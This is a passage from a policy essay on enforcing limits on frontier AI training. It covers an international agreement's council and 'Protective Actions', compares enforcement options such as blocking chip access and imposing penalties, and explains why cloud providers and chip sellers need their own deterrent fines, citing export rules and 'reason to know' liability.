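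As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks on a project, seizures of chips and military strikes on data centres. The member would normally have to try measures such as sanctions first, explain its aims publicly and stop once the threat was over. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

The council is the weakest part of this system. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it could order a surprise inspection only if both agreed. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. Inspectors would still be present at declared facilities, and both countries could use their intelligence agencies to look for hidden ones. But if one of the two openly broke the agreement, the other could respond only with sanctions, sabotage or force against a nuclear power, regardless of the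 agreement's terms on retaliation. The system looks much more convincing against smaller countries, which would lose access to chips if they broke the agreement.

The drafters acknowledge that there wasn't enough political will for the agreement. They also accept that it would give up some benefits of AI, expose sensitive information and create powers that an authoritarian government could misuse, though they think an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. Because the world's chips would still exist, a country that left the agreement might be able to build a dangerous model quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend the time needed to a decade or more, but at a much higher cost.

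The proposal may also be out of date. It lets people keep using existing models because, in August 2025, the drafters didn't think those models could do much to advance superintelligence. Models have improved a lot since then, and AI companies now use them for a growing share of their research. An agreement signed today might have to limit how people use existing models too.

### How the cases compare

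| Case | Blocking | Penalties | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer that cannot pay | Works if it has to buy or rent chips | Fines fail; prison may deter | It has no money to lose, but its staff can still go to prison |
| Developer that courts cannot reach | Works if its suppliers are within reach | Fail unless it has business or assets in the country | The state can give orders to the supplier but not to the developer |
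| Foreign company that needs imported chips | Slows it, with leaks | Work only if it wants foreign customers | It cannot yet replace the chips at home |
| Model whose existence is the harm | The only protection if threats fail | Come too late | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone |
| Reports, safety tests and internal use | Helps only where a test is a condition for going ahead | Main tool, stronger with inspectors | The company already has what it needs to break the rule |
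| Research on a few chips | Fails | Can deter people; detection is hard | Nobody can find every small cluster |
| Chips the developer owns, without built-in controls | Possible after about a year of preparation | Main tool until then | Someone has to modify the site or cut its power |
| Run below the threshold | Does not apply | Apply mostly after harm | The rule permits the run |
| State with its own chips | Slows it at most | No court can enforce them | It needs an agreement, inspections and outside pressure |

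### Why a gate needs penalties behind it

Even where only blocking can stop a developer, it usually depends on a penalty for someone else. A cloud company makes money by renting out chips, so it has no reason to turn away a good customer unless the law makes refusing the better choice.

Deterring the cloud company can take a much smaller fine than deterring the developer. Suppose a company rents out H100s at $2 an hour and keeps 30% of the price as profit. A run of 10^26 FLOP would bring it about $112 million in revenue and $34 million in profit. If the state catches half of all such deals, a fine of more than $67 million would deter the company. Deterring a developer that would gain $500 million from the run would take a fine of more than $1 billion.

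The developer could offer the cloud company a higher price. If it handed over its entire gain, the cloud company would make $534 million, and the fine would have to exceed $1.07 billion to deter it. But such an odd payment would be hard to hide from auditors, and a large cloud company would be risking the rest of its business. A large cloud company is also easier to find than a startup set up for one training run, and more likely to be able to pay the fine.

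American export law already works this way. An analysis from Fudan University describes General Prohibition 10, which applies to anyone who knows, or has reason to know, that a transaction involves a violation of the export rules. Both the user of a smuggled chip and companies that provide services for it can face fines, business restrictions and criminal charges. The analysis objects that this draws small buyers worldwide into an American regulatory system.

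Some rules also require sellers to look beyond their direct customers. According to Astral Codex Ten, chipmakers have since January 2026 had to meet new requirements that came with the decision to allow certain sales to China. They have to check their customers' identities, show that those customers check their own customers, and certify that the chips will be physically secure. An independent laboratory also has to confirm that the chips are no faster than the company says.

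The penalty has to depend on what the seller could reasonably have known. If the law punished sellers for every chip that ended up in the wrong place, they would protect themselves by turning away small or unfamiliar customers, most of whom would be doing nothing wrong. If it punished them only for what they actually knew, they would have a reason not to ask where the chips were going. The phrase "reason to know" is meant to avoid both problems, though prosecutors still have to prove that the seller had such a reason.

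Controls built into chips would depend less on what the chips' sellers did, but someone would still have to punish manufacturers that left the controls out and owners that removed them. If a developer used a cloud company in a country with no such penalties, the state could stop the training run only by controlling who supplied that company with chips.
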